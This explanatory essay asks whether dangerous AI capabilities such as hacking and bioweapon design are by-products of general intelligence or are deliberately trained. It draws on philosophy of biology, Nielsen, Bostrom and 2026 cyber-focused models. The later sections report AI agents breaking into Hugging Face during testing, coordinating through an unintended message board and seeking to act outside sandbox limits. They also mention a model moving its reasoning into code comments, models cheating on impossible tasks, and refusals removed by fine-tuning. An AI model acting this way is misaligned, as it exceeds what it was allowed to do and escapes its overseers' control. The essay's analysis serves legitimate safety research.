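# Are dangerous capabilities a by-product of general intelligence?

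## What it means for a dangerous capability to be a by-product

A dangerous capability is an ability that could cause large-scale harm if used, whatever its owner intends. Examples include designing a biological weapon and breaking into the computers that run a power grid. The term is common in AI safety research, where people disagree about how machines come to have such abilities. Some think they are a by-product of general intelligence, so anyone who builds a capable enough system will get them too. Others think developers mostly build them in on purpose. Still others think capable agents, human or artificial, acquire them because they help with so many other things.

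The usual example is the human ability to build nuclear weapons. Evolution could not have selected for it, because no nuclear explosion had occurred on Earth before people began splitting uranium and plutonium atoms, as a 2015 op-ed in the Los Angeles Times, *Stubborn like a musk ox*, points out. Natural selection presumably favoured some broader competence that much later allowed people to build the bomb. How much this implies for AI is disputed, partly because human abilities may also depend on culture. Quintin Pope argues in *Does human evolution imply a sharp left turn from AIs?* that they took off once culture let knowledge accumulate across generations. People also built the first atomic bombs deliberately, through the Manhattan Project, an American wartime programme. Nuclear weapons can therefore be described as both a by-product of evolution and the intended product of a government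 programme, so calling a capability a by-product is useful only if we specify the process.

### Abilities, tendencies and goals

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), an assessment by more than 100 experts, defines capabilities as the tasks or functions that a person or system can perform, and how competently, in specific conditions. The conditions matter because a model that fails at a task in a chat window may succeed when it has a web browser, a machine to run code on and a few hours.

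A propensity is how likely a system is to use an ability it has. According to the *Singapore Consensus* (Song, Xue and colleagues, 2025), a statement of research priorities from a conference of AI scientists, testing a system's capabilities shows which hazards exist, and testing its propensities shows how likely the system is to turn them into harm.

Capabilities and tendencies also behave differently when measured. In standard test theory the probability of success on a task is 1 / (1 + e^(−a(θ − b))), where θ is the test-taker's ability, b is the difficulty of the task and a is how sharply success rises as ability passes difficulty. More ability therefore never lowers the chance of success, whereas a tendency can be too strong as well as too weak. Suppose someone can choose $10 for certain, a 50% chance of $30 or a 1% chance of $500. The $30 gamble is worth most on average ($15, against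 $10 and $5), but a very cautious person would take the $10 and a very reckless one would try for the $500. In *Capabilities Ain't All You Need*, Romero-Alvarado, Martínez-Plumed and colleagues (2026) therefore multiply a rising curve by a falling one, so that success is likely only when the tendency is within a certain range. They pushed models from six families towards one end or the other of several tendencies, and found that capabilities and tendencies together predicted behaviour better than either did alone. The tendencies were mild ones, such as a liking for red over blue or a readiness to answer beyond one's knowledge. The result is not direct evidence about weapons, but it is decent evidence that ability and tendency are separate quantities.

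General ability means competence that carries over to many different tasks, including tasks outside a system's training. Song and colleagues define intelligence more broadly, as the ability to accomplish goals. That definition is reasonable for many purposes, but here it would assume the answer, because a more intelligent system would by definition be better at producing a weapon if that were somebody's goal. The narrower definition leaves open whether a system that is competent at ordinary tasks will also be competent at dangerous ones.

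An agent pursues a final goal for its own sake and an instrumental goal because it helps with some other goal. If a woman saves money for a train ticket to visit her sister, the visit is her final goal and saving the money is an instrumental one. Instrumental convergence is the thesis that agents with very different final goals would share many instrumental goals.

### What "trained for" means

A large language model is a network that takes in text and predicts what comes next, using billions of adjustable numbers called weights. In pre-training, the network predicts each next piece of an enormous quantity of text. An algorithm compares each prediction with the actual text and adjusts the weights to make the same mistake a little less likely. This takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*. In post-training,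 developers show the model worked examples and then apply reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts a task, a person or a program scores the attempt, and the algorithm makes high-scoring behaviour more likely. The score may reflect people's preferences or an automatic check, such as whether software runs or a mathematical answer is right. *Graph Engineering in the Era of LLM Agents* (2026) describes post-training as a way both to make the model's existing abilities reliable and controllable and to develop new ones for more complex tasks.

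A training target is whatever developers select data, tasks or rewards to produce. A by-product is an ability that results from a process aimed at something else. Much of what a model can do after pre-training is a by-product, including French grammar and toxicology, because developers train the model to predict text without specifying any particular skill. Calling an ability a by-product is easy to defend at that stage. It becomes harder when developers choose data with a skill in mind, and harder still in reinforcement learning, where they choose the tasks. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* notes that since January 2025 improvements have come increasingly from post-training and from extra computation at the time of use, and less from model size. It also notes that the public knows little about how companies develop their most advanced models. Outsiders usually cannot see the list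 of training tasks, so they have difficulty checking a claim that nobody trained a model to do something.

A capability can be a by-product of training even if the developer expects it. The same report reserves the term "emergent capabilities" for abilities that arise unexpectedly and are hard to predict even with full knowledge of the training set-up. A company that trains a model to repair software, for example, can expect it to get better at finding the flaws that attackers look for. That skill is a by-product if the company chose the training tasks only to improve repairs.

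### Selection of and selection for

Biologists and philosophers worked through a similar problem decades before language models existed. Elliott Sober, a philosopher of biology, illustrated it in 1984 with a child's sorting toy, which Luque (2016) describes in *From Toys to Games*. The toy has four levels, with wide holes in the top one and narrower holes further down. Balls of various sizes and colours start at the top, and when a child shakes the toy, only the smallest reach the bottom. The smallest balls also happen to be green, so there is selection *of* green balls, in the sense that they are the ones that end up at the bottom. But the selection is *for* smallness, because a ball's colour has no effect on whether it falls through the holes.

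Sober (2008), in *Fodor's Bubbe Meise Against Darwinism*, says there is selection for a trait when having it causes organisms to survive and reproduce better, and selection of a trait when organisms that have it are fitter on average, for whatever reason. One way to tell the two apart is to ask what would have happened if the traits had been combined differently. In the toy, a small red ball would have fallen through and a large green one would have stayed on top, so the toy selects for small size. The philosopher Jerry Fodor doubted that nature contains facts of this kind, since evolution has no breeder with a purpose and, in his view, no laws about which traits succeed. But he granted that the toy's construction determines which trait it selects for. Sober replies that nature has mechanisms too, and that biologists have excellent evidence of selection for DDT resistance in agricultural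 pests. Sober's argument seems stronger. In AI training the mechanism is easier to inspect than in nature, because programmers wrote the scoring rule.

Luque thinks a sieve is a poor model of evolution. Suppose ten birds reach an island with enough food for all, and one pair digests food twice as fast as the rest. Every bird leaves offspring, but fast digestion still spreads because it gives that pair more time to breed. Luque built a small simulation to replace the sieve, in which each blue ball makes two copies of itself per generation and each red ball makes one. By the sixth generation there are 243 blue balls and 32 red, all the same size, and no ball has disappeared. There is selection for being blue and none for size. Training a language model is even less like a sieve, since the algorithm repeatedly alters one network instead of sorting finished ones. Sober's distinction still applies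 without the sieve because it concerns causes.

What training favours can differ from what developers intend. For example, a model that knows how poisons act on the body predicts medical text better, so training favours that knowledge even if no developer considered it. Skill at planning a poisoning may not have improved any score, and may only have come along with knowledge that did. Both are by-products because no developer aimed for them, but removing them would have different effects. Without the medical knowledge, the model would be worse at the task it was trained on. Removing the planning skill would leave its score unchanged, provided the skill could be removed without damaging anything else.

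A church in Venice illustrates the question of whether a by-product can be cleanly separated from what produced it. In *The spandrels of San Marco and the Panglossian paradigm* (1979), Stephen Jay Gould and Richard Lewontin attacked the habit of dividing an organism into separate traits and inventing an adaptive story for each. Their example was the tapering triangles, which they called spandrels, that appear where the round arches of San Marco meet under its dome. Any dome set on arches leaves corners to deal with, but mosaics fill these so well that a visitor might think the architect wanted the triangles for the mosaics. *The spandrels of San Marco or rather the pendentives* explains that the triangles are really pendentives, which carry the load of the dome to the columns, but concedes that this doesn't affect the biological point.

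In the toy, the small balls are green only because somebody painted them that way, whereas the corners under a dome result from geometry. But even that link depends on which other designs would work. Daniel Dennett, another philosopher, suggested that builders could have used brackets or squinches (small arches across a corner) instead. According to the essay, those would have worked only for much smaller domes. Similarly, a method that keeps a dangerous ability out of a small AI model might fail in a large one, or it might not. We can't tell which just from knowing that the ability is a by-product.

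### Side effects, means and whose goal

Nobody built the triangles to hold mosaics, but once the triangles were there, craftsmen chose to use them that way. The phrase "instrumental byproduct" conflates a side effect with a means. People choose a means for what it brings about, but they don't choose a side effect. A locksmith who studies locks in order to fit them will also be able to open other people's, and may never think about it. A locksmith who practises picking locks to let clients back into their homes has chosen that skill. An ability can start as a side effect and later become a means, or be a side effect for one party and a means for another, but each claim needs its own evidence.

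Whether a dangerous capability is a by-product also depends on whose goal is in question. Suppose a model can write exploits, which are working methods of turning a software flaw into unauthorised access or control. If its developer only wanted a good programmer, the exploits are a side effect. If the developer trained it to find flaws before criminals do, they are a target and also a means to better security. For a thief who uses the model, an exploit is a means to money. An AI agent, a system that plans and acts over many steps with little supervision, might break into a server to get a file it needs for an ordinary task. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* defines alignment as a propensity to act in line with human intentions. That definition also depends on whose intentions are meant, which may be those of developers, users, particular communities or society as a whole.

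The system's own goals are the hardest to establish. Song and colleagues write that scientists still largely do not understand what coherent goals, if any, today's leading systems have, so alignment research in practice studies behaviour. *the selfish machine*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, asks why a machine that natural selection did not shape would want to dominate anybody, given that intelligence alone does not dictate goals. That is a fair objection to anyone who simply assumes an ambitious machine. It does not apply to the agent that breaks into the server, because a task from a user and an obstacle in the way are enough to explain the break-in. Observers can establish that the agent used an ability as a means by following how it broke in, took the file and finished the job, without deciding whether it wanted anything for its own sake.

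### Four separate claims

People who call dangerous abilities a by-product of intelligence may be asserting any of four things.

| Claim | A case where it holds | A case where it fails | Evidence that bears on it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. The ability arises without being a training target | Developers train a model to repair software, and it also learns to attack it | Developers reward a model for successful attacks | Records of the data, tasks and rewards that developers chose |
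| 2. The ability cannot be separated from general ability | It draws only on knowledge and reasoning that harmless work also needs | It depends on specialist data that developers can leave out | Attempts to leave out or remove the ability, with tests of what else the model loses |
| 3. Agents seek or use the ability as a means | An agent breaks into a server to finish an errand | A model has the ability, and neither it nor any user ever employs it | What agents and people do when the ability would help them |
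| 4. No one need want harm for its own sake | A state builds a bomb to deter an attack | The harm would occur only if somebody wanted deaths as such | The motives of the people involved, and the tasks they give to machines |

Any of these can be true while another is false. A military laboratory might train a model specifically for an ability that every equally capable model would have had anyway, so the ability would be both a target of training and inseparable from general capability. A government that builds a weapon for deterrence wants it as a means and may hope never to use it, but the weapon is still the aim of the programme and not a by-product. An ability that nobody targeted may go unused for years, or developers may find that they can remove it without losing much else.

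The claim about motives, that malice may be present but isn't necessary, is the easiest to accept. Even someone who thinks that people always build dangerous abilities on purpose can agree with it. It matters in practice because a company that screens its customers for bad intentions will not catch a user whose agent does an innocent task in a dangerous way.

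## The case that dangerous abilities come with general understanding

In the early twentieth century, physicists developed quantum mechanics to explain how atoms and light behave. The theory later led to semiconductors and much of modern materials science and molecular biology, and it helped lead to nuclear weapons. In *ASI existential risk* (2025), the physicist Michael Nielsen argues that nobody could have had those benefits without the weapons. In his view, any deep understanding of reality is dual use, meaning it has both beneficial and harmful applications.

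His subject is artificial superintelligence, or ASI, by which he means a system that outperforms people at virtually any cognitive task and can also act in the physical world. He assumes that somebody has built one and asks what follows. The argument goes roughly like this:

1. Deep understanding of how the world works is dual use.
2. People will build AI systems that seek such understanding, because the benefits are enormous.
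3. Harmful truths lie close to useful ones, so a system that is good at finding the useful ones will find the harmful ones too.
4. Restrictions on individual systems will not contain this for long, because some developers will leave them out and some users will remove them.
5. Some of the discoveries may be so cheap and destructive that a small group could use them to kill a large part of humanity.
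6. Superintelligence is therefore dangerous whether or not any system escapes human control.

Steps 1 to 3 make up the by-product view. If they hold, a developer who wants only medicines and better batteries will also end up with a system that can work out how to cause mass harm. Steps 4 and 5 concern how much harm would follow.

### From useful truths to dangerous ones

The argument depends mostly on step 3, and the best support for that step comes from biology. Some gene therapies use modified viruses to carry genes into a patient's cells, and many groups hope that AI will help design better ones. Nielsen (2026) points out in *Which Future?* that these treatments only work if people learn to control things like immune evasion and the rate of lethal side effects. Someone who has learned to lower that rate can often raise it too. Researchers can also produce harmful results by accident, as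 when a group in the 2000s created a mousepox virus that killed even vaccinated mice.

The dial does not explain nuclear weapons, as Nielsen concedes in a footnote. A nuclear explosion depends on a runaway chain reaction, which is different in kind from a larger amount of something useful. He falls back on a broader claim, that deeper understanding gives people more control over matter and that we have no reason to assume this control will favour good ends. That claim is plausible but weaker, because it doesn't imply that every useful discovery is close to a dangerous one. In some fields very few are, and research on how distant galaxies formed, for example, has not so far helped anyone build a weapon.

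In 2025 Nielsen wrote that truth-seeking systems would "inevitably" uncover dangerous truths. A year later he put more stress on choice, arguing that the number of possible technologies grows so fast that people will never invent most of them, so the ideas and institutions that guide research affect what they find. The later position seems better supported, and one of his own examples fits it. Mirror bacteria are hypothetical organisms whose molecules are mirror images of the normal ones, and some scientists think immune systems would fail to recognise them. Researchers were working on some of the basic elements out of curiosity until 2024, when many of them jointly published a warning and gave up the work. They had learned of the danger through ordinary science before anybody had the organism.

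Knowing that something is possible is also different from being able to do it. Ted Taylor, a leading American designer of nuclear weapons, told the writer John McPhee that one way to make a bomb was so simple that he did not want to describe it. His remarks prompted at least two people to work out plausible designs. As far as Nielsen knows, nobody has built one, perhaps because the nuclear material is so hard to get. A superintelligence that could act in the world would presumably be better at overcoming such obstacles, although he accepts that physics and economics would still constrain it. For a model that only answers questions, the gap between a dangerous truth and a dangerous capability may be large.

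Nielsen gives two reasons to doubt that companies can solve the problem by training their systems to refuse dangerous requests. First, people disagree about which truths are too dangerous to reveal, and armies and open-source groups will draw the line in different places from consumer companies. Second, refusals are cheap to remove. A group led by the biologist Kevin Esvelt spent a few hundred dollars on fine-tuning (further training) an openly available language model, which made it far more helpful to someone seeking pandemic agents. Nielsen compares the search for a safe AI system to an attempt to make matches safe. Societies deal with fire mostly by changing the match's surroundings, through building codes, materials and alarms, and the United States was spending more than $300 billion a year on this by 2014. These are good reasons to doubt that refusals will reliably prevent misuse,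 but they do not show that the model had to have the dangerous ability in the first place.

Anthony Aguirre, another physicist, shares much of the worry but rejects step 2. In *Keep the Future Human* (2025), he agrees that many risks would remain even if AI systems reliably did what people wanted. However, he thinks people could get most of the benefits from "Tool AI", which would be very capable without combining high autonomy, broad generality and superhuman intelligence.

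Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, two AI safety researchers who want a halt to the development of superintelligence, doubt that a system can be both narrow and powerful enough to matter much. *What if AI companies only deploy their AIs for non-dangerous actions?*, part of the online supplement to their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, discusses a proposal to build an AI that would only talk to politicians. They argue that to persuade people at a superhuman level, the AI would have to model them in detail, and that whatever let it do that would work on other problems too, just as an AI trained to drive red cars will also drive blue ones. They add that chess computers beat the best humans in the 1990s without transforming the economy, whereas chatbots needed much more generality and made people expect a large economic change.

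This is a fair point about persuasion, but AlphaFold is a reasonable counterexample to the general claim. It predicts only the shapes of proteins and cannot hold a conversation, but biologists find it extremely useful. The comparison with cars also depends on the dangerous task being nearly the same as the harmless one. That is probably true of repairing software and attacking it, but it is less clear for writing good prose and running a laboratory. Even so, narrowness would not make a tool harmless, because one that worked only on viruses would still be dual use.

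### The vulnerable world hypothesis

Step 5 comes from the philosopher Nick Bostrom, whose *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019) compares invention to drawing balls from an urn. Most of the balls so far have been white, meaning beneficial, and others have been shades of grey. A black ball would be a technology that by default destroys the civilisation that invents it. We cannot put a ball back once we have drawn it, and Bostrom thinks we have avoided a black one more by luck than by good policy.

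He illustrates this with an alternative history of the atomic bomb. Real bombs need several kilograms of plutonium or highly enriched uranium, which are difficult and expensive to make. Suppose instead that anyone could set off a nuclear explosion with a piece of glass, a metal object and a battery. A government that learned of this might ban nuclear physics, but it could not explain the ban without giving the secret away. Some students would work out what was being hidden, and foreign scientists would discover it independently. The authorities could then try to confiscate the world's glass and batteries, but probably only after several cities had been destroyed. Physicists in the 1930s could not have known beforehand that a bomb would be hard to make.

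Bostrom's hypothesis is that if technological development continues, people will at some point gain capabilities that make the devastation of civilisation extremely likely, unless the world leaves what he calls the semi-anarchic default condition. In that condition, states cannot reliably stop individuals and small groups from doing things that almost everybody opposes, and countries cannot reliably solve global problems together when vital security interests are at stake. People's motives also vary so widely that a few would destroy civilisation even at great cost to themselves. By devastation he means something at least as bad as the death of 15% of the world's population, now about 1.2 billion people, or a fall of more than half in global output that lasts over a decade.

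The danger of a technology depends on how destructive it is and how many people can use it. If one person in a million would use a certain weapon given the chance, it will probably go unused when only ten people can operate it, but if a hundred million can, about a hundred of them would be willing to. Advanced AI could increase the danger by supplying expertise that used to take years to acquire, even if it invents nothing new.

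Bostrom considers it an open question whether the hypothesis is true, but thinks it would be unreasonable to be confident that it is false. Nielsen considers it likely to be true. He describes a long exchange with an acquaintance who found it extremely unlikely, and admits that neither could prove his case. More recently he has preferred to ask how vulnerable the world is at a given time. In 1900 the great powers could cause enormous destruction but could not have ended humanity. By 1960 they plausibly could, using a sizeable share of the world's resources. Nielsen thinks smaller groups can now plausibly cause world-changing destruction through bioengineering. His newer question is more useful because answering it doesn't require guessing which technologies remain to be discovered.

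The hypothesis makes the argument important but does little to support the by-product view. A black ball could come from a weapons laboratory as easily as from a search for medicines. Someone could also reject the hypothesis and still think every capable AI system will have some dangerous abilities.

### What human evolution shows

Yudkowsky and Soares also argue from biology in *Is “general intelligence” a meaningful concept?*, another page of their supplement. They note that a peregrine falcon can dive at 240 miles an hour and a sperm whale can go miles below the surface, but humans have flown faster and dived deeper in machines they designed. Our ancestors rarely faced an engineering problem harder than making a spear, so aircraft and moon rockets are by-products of natural selection, just as the bomb is.

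They explain the difference between narrow and general learning with two people who move to a new town. Alice memorises the route to each place she needs, while Beth studies a map. Alice may be quicker on her usual routes, but Beth can find her way to places she has never visited. The analogy also suggests why a dangerous ability might be hard to separate from general ability. A map good enough to get Beth to the hardware store will usually also get her to the reservoir, whatever her reason for studying it.

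Biologists have found this kind of ability puzzling because selection works on problems that recur over many generations, and it is unclear how it could produce minds that handle new ones. Koenigshofer (2017), in *General Intelligence*, proposes that the mind adapted to abstract relations that did recur, even though the situations containing them kept changing. Cause and effect is presumably one such relation. Frank (2026), in *Generalization as the great leap in evolvability*, draws on machine learning to make a related point. A nervous system might learn the exact outline of a rattlesnake and miss every other snake, or it might learn what snakes have in common. If something like this is right, selection favored a grasp of general relations, and the ability to design a reactor came with it much later.

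Evolution never selected for nuclear engineering, yet it produced humans, who are capable of it. This shows that a process can produce a dangerous ability without selecting for it, but not that such an outcome is likely. Evolution also produced millions of species that build nothing of the kind, and humans are the only example we have of one that does. Yudkowsky and Soares admit that nobody has a mature formal theory of generality. *General intelligence*, an entry on the forum LessWrong, notes that broad ability and roughly human-level performance go together in people but may not in a mind with a very different design.

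Defenders of the evolutionary argument must assume that AI training also rewards general methods over a collection of special tricks, and that those methods extend to dangerous tasks without much specific practice. In *A central AI alignment problem* (2022), Soares forecasts something similar, expecting AI systems at some point to start working very well in areas far beyond their training. Richard Ngo, another AI researcher, distinguishes systems that developers optimise separately for each task from systems that handle new tasks by generalising from old ones. He expects the first approach to achieve a lot wherever data are plentiful, as in driving and parts of medicine and law. But nobody can practise running a company millions of times, so he expects an AI that can run one to have learned its skills on other tasks. The evolutionary argument applies well to that kind of AI but hardly at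 all to one that learned each task separately, and present models are somewhere between the two.

### Culture and the critics of the analogy

In *The Secret of Our Success* (2015), the anthropologist Joseph Henrich argues that people owe their technical power mainly to accumulated cultural knowledge, which no individual could work out alone, rather than to the cleverness of their ancestors. One of his examples is the expedition of Robert Burke and William Wills, who ran out of supplies in the Australian interior in 1861. They tried to live on nardoo, a fern that the local Yandruwandha people ate safely, but they didn't fully follow the local method of preparing it. They grew weaker while eating plenty of it, and both died. They were presumably no less intelligent than the Yandruwandha, but they lacked the knowledge the Yandruwandha had built up over many generations.

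Rockets also fit Henrich's account. Some of the engineers behind the American moon rocket were Germans who had built the V-2 missile, so even that famous feat of general intelligence drew on experience from a particular weapons programme.

Henrich is probably right that an individual human mind, however general, does not come with the ability to build a bomb. This weakens the claim that intelligence alone is enough, but it matters less for language models because developers train them on an enormous amount of what people have written. A model starts with much of the inherited knowledge that Burke and Wills lacked. Nielsen makes a similar point in reply to people who say that AI merely assembles what is already in the scientific literature. He says that outstanding scientists spend much of their time doing the same thing. Henrich's view makes the content of the training data more important.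 If dangerous abilities depend on particular bodies of knowledge, developers may be able to leave some of them out. Models may also lack practical know-how that nobody has written down.

In *Evolution provides no evidence for the sharp left turn*, Quintin Pope (2023) also credits culture with the human take-off, but he uses the point to argue against comparing AI training to evolution. He supposes that a brain makes two small changes to itself every second. Over a 20-year generation that comes to about 1.2 billion changes, while evolution makes one. If even a ten-thousandth of what people learn passes to their children, culture still moves about 100,000 times faster than genes. Pope concludes that culture removed a bottleneck that AI training never had, because developers do not raise billions of separate learners, delete them and keep only a slight adjustment to the starting design.

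Quintin Pope compares those who reason from evolution to car makers who study a rival whose cars keep exploding. In his analogy, the cars explode because the rival is run by insane space clowns who used landmines as hubcaps, so other manufacturers can learn practically nothing from them. Zvi Mowshowitz objects in *Response to Quintin Pope's Evolution Provides No Evidence* that the same standard would rule out most historical comparisons, since the details always differ. Pope replies that two situations can look alike but have completely different causes. He is right in principle, but it is harder to say how far this applies here, because the causes of the human take-off are still uncertain. Many animals also learn by imitating their parents but have not built cities.

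Pope mainly argues against the forecast of a sudden jump in AI abilities. The by-product view doesn't depend on that forecast, because a dangerous ability that grew slowly alongside general ability would still be a by-product. Ngo also doubts sudden jumps. According to *Ngo's view on alignment difficulty*, he thinks human brains are too similar to chimpanzee brains, and the two lines split too recently, for there to have been a major change in how they work.

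Pope attributes the breadth of human ability to science, which kept extending what people could learn from. He sees no reason to expect AI to suddenly become more general without a similar extension of its training data. If he is right, an AI would become good at dangerous work only when its training came close to that work. Yudkowsky and Soares disagree, and records of what particular models learned, and from what, could help settle the question. For example, the AI company Anthropic says it did not specifically train the hacking skills of its model Mythos Preview.

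### Ability without ambition

Other critics share the doubt raised in *the selfish machine* that a machine that did not evolve would want power. The psychologist Steven Pinker makes this case in *Enlightenment Now* (2018), as do the neuroscientist Anthony Zador and the AI researcher Yann LeCun in their 2019 article *Don't Fear the Terminator*.

The by-product view concerns what a system can do, so it doesn't depend on whether a machine would turn on its makers. A model with no desires at all could still explain to a user how to poison a reservoir. Nielsen thinks people often make the mistake of dismissing the danger altogether because they find a rogue machine implausible, and names Pinker as an example.

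People can supply the motive to cause harm. Aum Shinrikyo, a Japanese cult with more than 10,000 recruits by the mid-1990s, ran programmes to develop chemical and biological weapons, and some of its leaders sought to bring about the end of the world. By Nielsen's account, its attacks killed dozens of people and affected thousands. He also expects developers to build systems with more agency despite criticism, because agency makes personal assistants, trading programs and military robots sell better. This means that fewer systems will simply wait for questions, though it does not show that they will seek power.

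Motives may still affect which abilities exist. People tens of thousands of years ago had brains much like ours, but none of them could have built a reactor. Their descendants first needed centuries of physics, which many of them pursued for its own sake. That general understanding made a nuclear bomb possible, but building one still took several years of expensive work by people who specifically wanted it. A very capable AI might shorten this last stage to a few hours, or it might still need somebody to train it for the task.

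## The case that dangerous abilities are deliberately built

In July 2026, AI agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, while OpenAI was testing their hacking skills. In *Who Taught the Models to Do That?*, the technology writer Drew Breunig (2026) criticizes news reports for focusing on what the agents chose to do and leaving out the people who had trained them. He found the attack surprising, but argues that AI companies had spent years deliberately building the abilities behind it.

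### What companies trained their agents to do

Breunig takes most of his evidence from the companies themselves. In a job advertisement, the OpenAI team that trains agents says it is building persistent, proactive systems that can operate computers and work with other agents. Persistence makes commercial sense because a coding agent that gives up early is not much use to a programmer. OpenAI promoted one of its 2025 models partly on its training in long tasks, and it encourages users of GPT-5.6 to divide large jobs among several agents working at once. In June 2025, Anthropic described a similar arrangement in which one model saves a plan and hands parts of the work to others. Models also learn in training to reason in writing, and they will do so almost anywhere they can put text. When an experimenter restricted Qwen 3.6's reasoning, the model began reasoning in its code comments.

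The agents that attacked Hugging Face kept working on impossible tasks, wrote instructions for one another and divided up the work. Breunig is surprised only that they did this through a message board nobody had meant them to use.

His most useful evidence is a post that OpenAI published a few days after the attack, before the full story came out. OpenAI wrote that earlier models stopped and returned to the user when they reached the limits of their test environment, while the new model often kept trying and sometimes looked for ways to act outside those limits. The older models may have known less about how to get out, but they also tried less. Persistence is therefore partly a propensity, and developers can raise or lower it without making a model much more or less intelligent. Anthropic has tried to lower a related propensity. It tested whether its models would admit defeat or cheat on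 impossible coding tasks, and changed the rewards in training to discourage cheating.

### Building a skill and building its parts

Suppose a firm teaches its staff to climb, use power tools and work in teams at night. The staff could now burgle a tall building, although the firm never taught them burglary. If the firm only wanted to repair roofs, their skill at burglary is a by-product.

Most of Breunig's evidence is of this kind. He says that persistence, note-taking and coordination make models better coding agents. If companies trained these skills for that reason, the ability to carry out a large break-in is also a by-product, and his argument partly restates the by-product view. But he does refute the idea that such abilities simply appear as models become more intelligent, without anyone making a choice that matters.

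Breunig also makes the by-product view more specific. The ability to run a long attack may come with a particular product, the autonomous coding agent, more than with intelligence itself. A company could presumably train a model that understood software equally well but stopped the first time it was blocked. That model would be less dangerous and also less useful, but nobody has shown how much usefulness would be lost. If the loss is very small, Breunig is right to put most of the responsibility on the developers. If it is large, the developers still made a choice, but their competitors will probably make the same one.

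### Models trained for security work

The argument is stronger where companies have aimed at the dangerous ability itself. Anthropic's *Building AI for cyber defenders* (2025) describes its Claude models' earlier skill at finding and exploiting software flaws as a by-product of building generally useful assistants. The company said it no longer wanted to rely on general progress alone. For Claude Sonnet 4.5, it assigned a small research team to improve the model's ability to find flaws in code, patch them and test simulated systems for weaknesses. The team deliberately avoided training that clearly favoured attackers, such as practice in writing malware.

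Sonnet 4.5 solved 76.5% of a set of hacking-contest problems when given ten attempts at each, compared with 35.9% for a model Anthropic had released that February. It also equalled or beat Opus 4.1, a more expensive model only two months older, in many security tasks. Some of this improvement presumably came from general progress, but we can't tell how much because Anthropic did not report how a version without the extra training would have done.

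OpenAI has confirmed that it did the same kind of training. *Introducing GPT‑5.3‑Codex* (2026) describes the model, released in February, as the first that the company had "directly trained to identify software vulnerabilities". The announcement gives no separate reason for the training, although the same passage discusses helping defenders find and fix flaws faster. OpenAI also treated the model as its first with "High" cybersecurity capability, which roughly means that it could remove the bottlenecks that stop attackers from working on a large scale. The company did this as a precaution, without definitive evidence that the model had that capability.

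Training GPT-5.3-Codex directly to find software flaws had a surprisingly small effect on some tests. OpenAI's *GPT-5.3-Codex System Card* (2026) reports that the model only matched its predecessor, GPT-5.2-Codex, on professional-level hacking contests. On a test of breaking into web applications, it scored 90%, against 87% for GPT-5.2-Codex. The launch announcement shows a larger rise on hacking challenges, from 67.4% to 77.6%. The two documents may count success differently, since the system card allows twelve attempts at each contest problem, which would hide an improvement in reliability. Even so, GPT-5.2-Codex was already nearly as good on several measures, and OpenAI says it had not directly trained that model to find flaws, which is decent evidence for the by-product view.

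OpenAI later made a series of models specifically for security. Its *Trusted access for the next era of cyber defense* (2026), published in April, introduced GPT-5.4-Cyber, which the company had "purposely fine-tuned for additional cyber capabilities". One of these was analysing compiled programs without their source code, which security workers do to check for malware. However, OpenAI's *Scaling Trusted Access for Cyber with GPT‑5.5 and GPT‑5.5‑Cyber* (2026) explains that the company trained the first version of GPT-5.5-Cyber, from May, mainly to refuse fewer requests, and did not expect it to be much more capable than the ordinary GPT-5.5.

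The full version followed in June, and OpenAI's *Daybreak* (2026) gives scores for both models:

| What the test measures | GPT-5.5 | GPT-5.5-Cyber |
|---|---|---|
| Reproducing known flaws | 81.8% | 85.6% |
| Finding flaws in complex software and demonstrating them | 63.1% | 69.8% |
| Turning known flaws into working exploits | 25.95% | 39.5% |

The specialised model did better on all three, with by far the largest gain on writing exploits, the skill closest to attacking. Some of the gain may come from fewer refusals. The comparison also doesn't show how a model with no security training would score, because OpenAI may have trained GPT-5.5 to find flaws too.

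By August the company was aiming at clearly dangerous abilities. OpenAI's *Expanding Daybreak as the Cyber Defense Window Narrows* (2026) introduced GPT-5.6-Cyber, which the company had trained to find previously unknown flaws, combine several exploits into one attack, and accept more requests. GPT-5.6-Cyber completed 95.0% of a set of advanced hacking requests, while GPT-5.6 Sol, the general model it was built on, completed 1.5%. The gap mostly reflects willingness to comply, since each model did better on two of four tests of skill. GPT-5.6-Cyber was better at writing exploits from known flaws and at judging new ones, while Sol did better on a harder exploit-writing test and on an exercise in finding and reporting flaws. OpenAI thinks GPT-5.6-Cyber lost points on that exercise because its reports were sometimes too short.

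The general models soon became very dangerous too. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) announced in September that GPT-6 Astra, which the company released widely, was its first model to reach the "Critical" level. With the right tools and access, it can find new flaws in many well-protected systems and ways to exploit them, without a person guiding each step. The specialised version came two months later. OpenAI's *GPT‑6 Cyber* describes a model trained to find and confirm exploitable flaws within limits that researchers set, and Riley (2026), in *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Cyber*, identifies it as an Astra model.

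Developers sometimes build dangerous abilities on purpose, and doing so makes a difference. It is less clear whether the abilities depend on it. To show that they do, someone would have to find a model that was never trained on security work, is as capable as Astra in other ways, and is bad at hacking.

### What the training was for

Both companies say that they want to help defenders. A defender has to find a flaw before patching it, and sometimes has to write an exploit to prove that the flaw matters. OpenAI points out that a request to find vulnerabilities in code could come from someone preparing a patch or someone preparing an attack, so it relies partly on checking who its customers are. *OpenAI debuts new cybersecurity-focused AI model amid growing alarm* (Shao, 2026) reports that the company initially limited GPT-6 Cyber to a small number of approved customers because of concerns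 that the model could make cyberattacks much worse in the wrong hands.

These models are clear exceptions to the claim that nobody deliberately builds dangerous abilities. They aren't evidence that anyone wanted harm, because OpenAI trained them to develop exploits in order to improve security.

Governments are also customers. By June 2026 OpenAI had agreed to give Australia, Canada, France, Germany, Japan, South Korea and EU institutions trusted access to its models for cyber defence. A year earlier Anthropic had announced Claude Gov, a set of models for American national security agencies. It said these models refused less often when handling classified material and understood intelligence documents better. These are abilities for defence and analysis, and neither announcement is evidence that a government has ordered a model for attack. But a government that did so would have good reasons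 to keep it secret, so the public record could easily understate how often dangerous abilities are deliberately built.

### Dangerous tools without general intelligence

*AI doesn't need to be general to be dangerous*, an opinion piece in the AI newsletter Transformer, compares a model that is powerful only in biology to a toddler with a gun. It argues that an expert with bad intentions could use such a model to develop a new biological weapon.

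Biological design tools are the usual example. These models are trained on data such as protein or DNA sequences, and they propose new molecules with properties that a researcher wants. People use them to look for drugs, vaccines and industrial enzymes. Most are as narrow as AlphaFold, but they could also help design harmful molecules.

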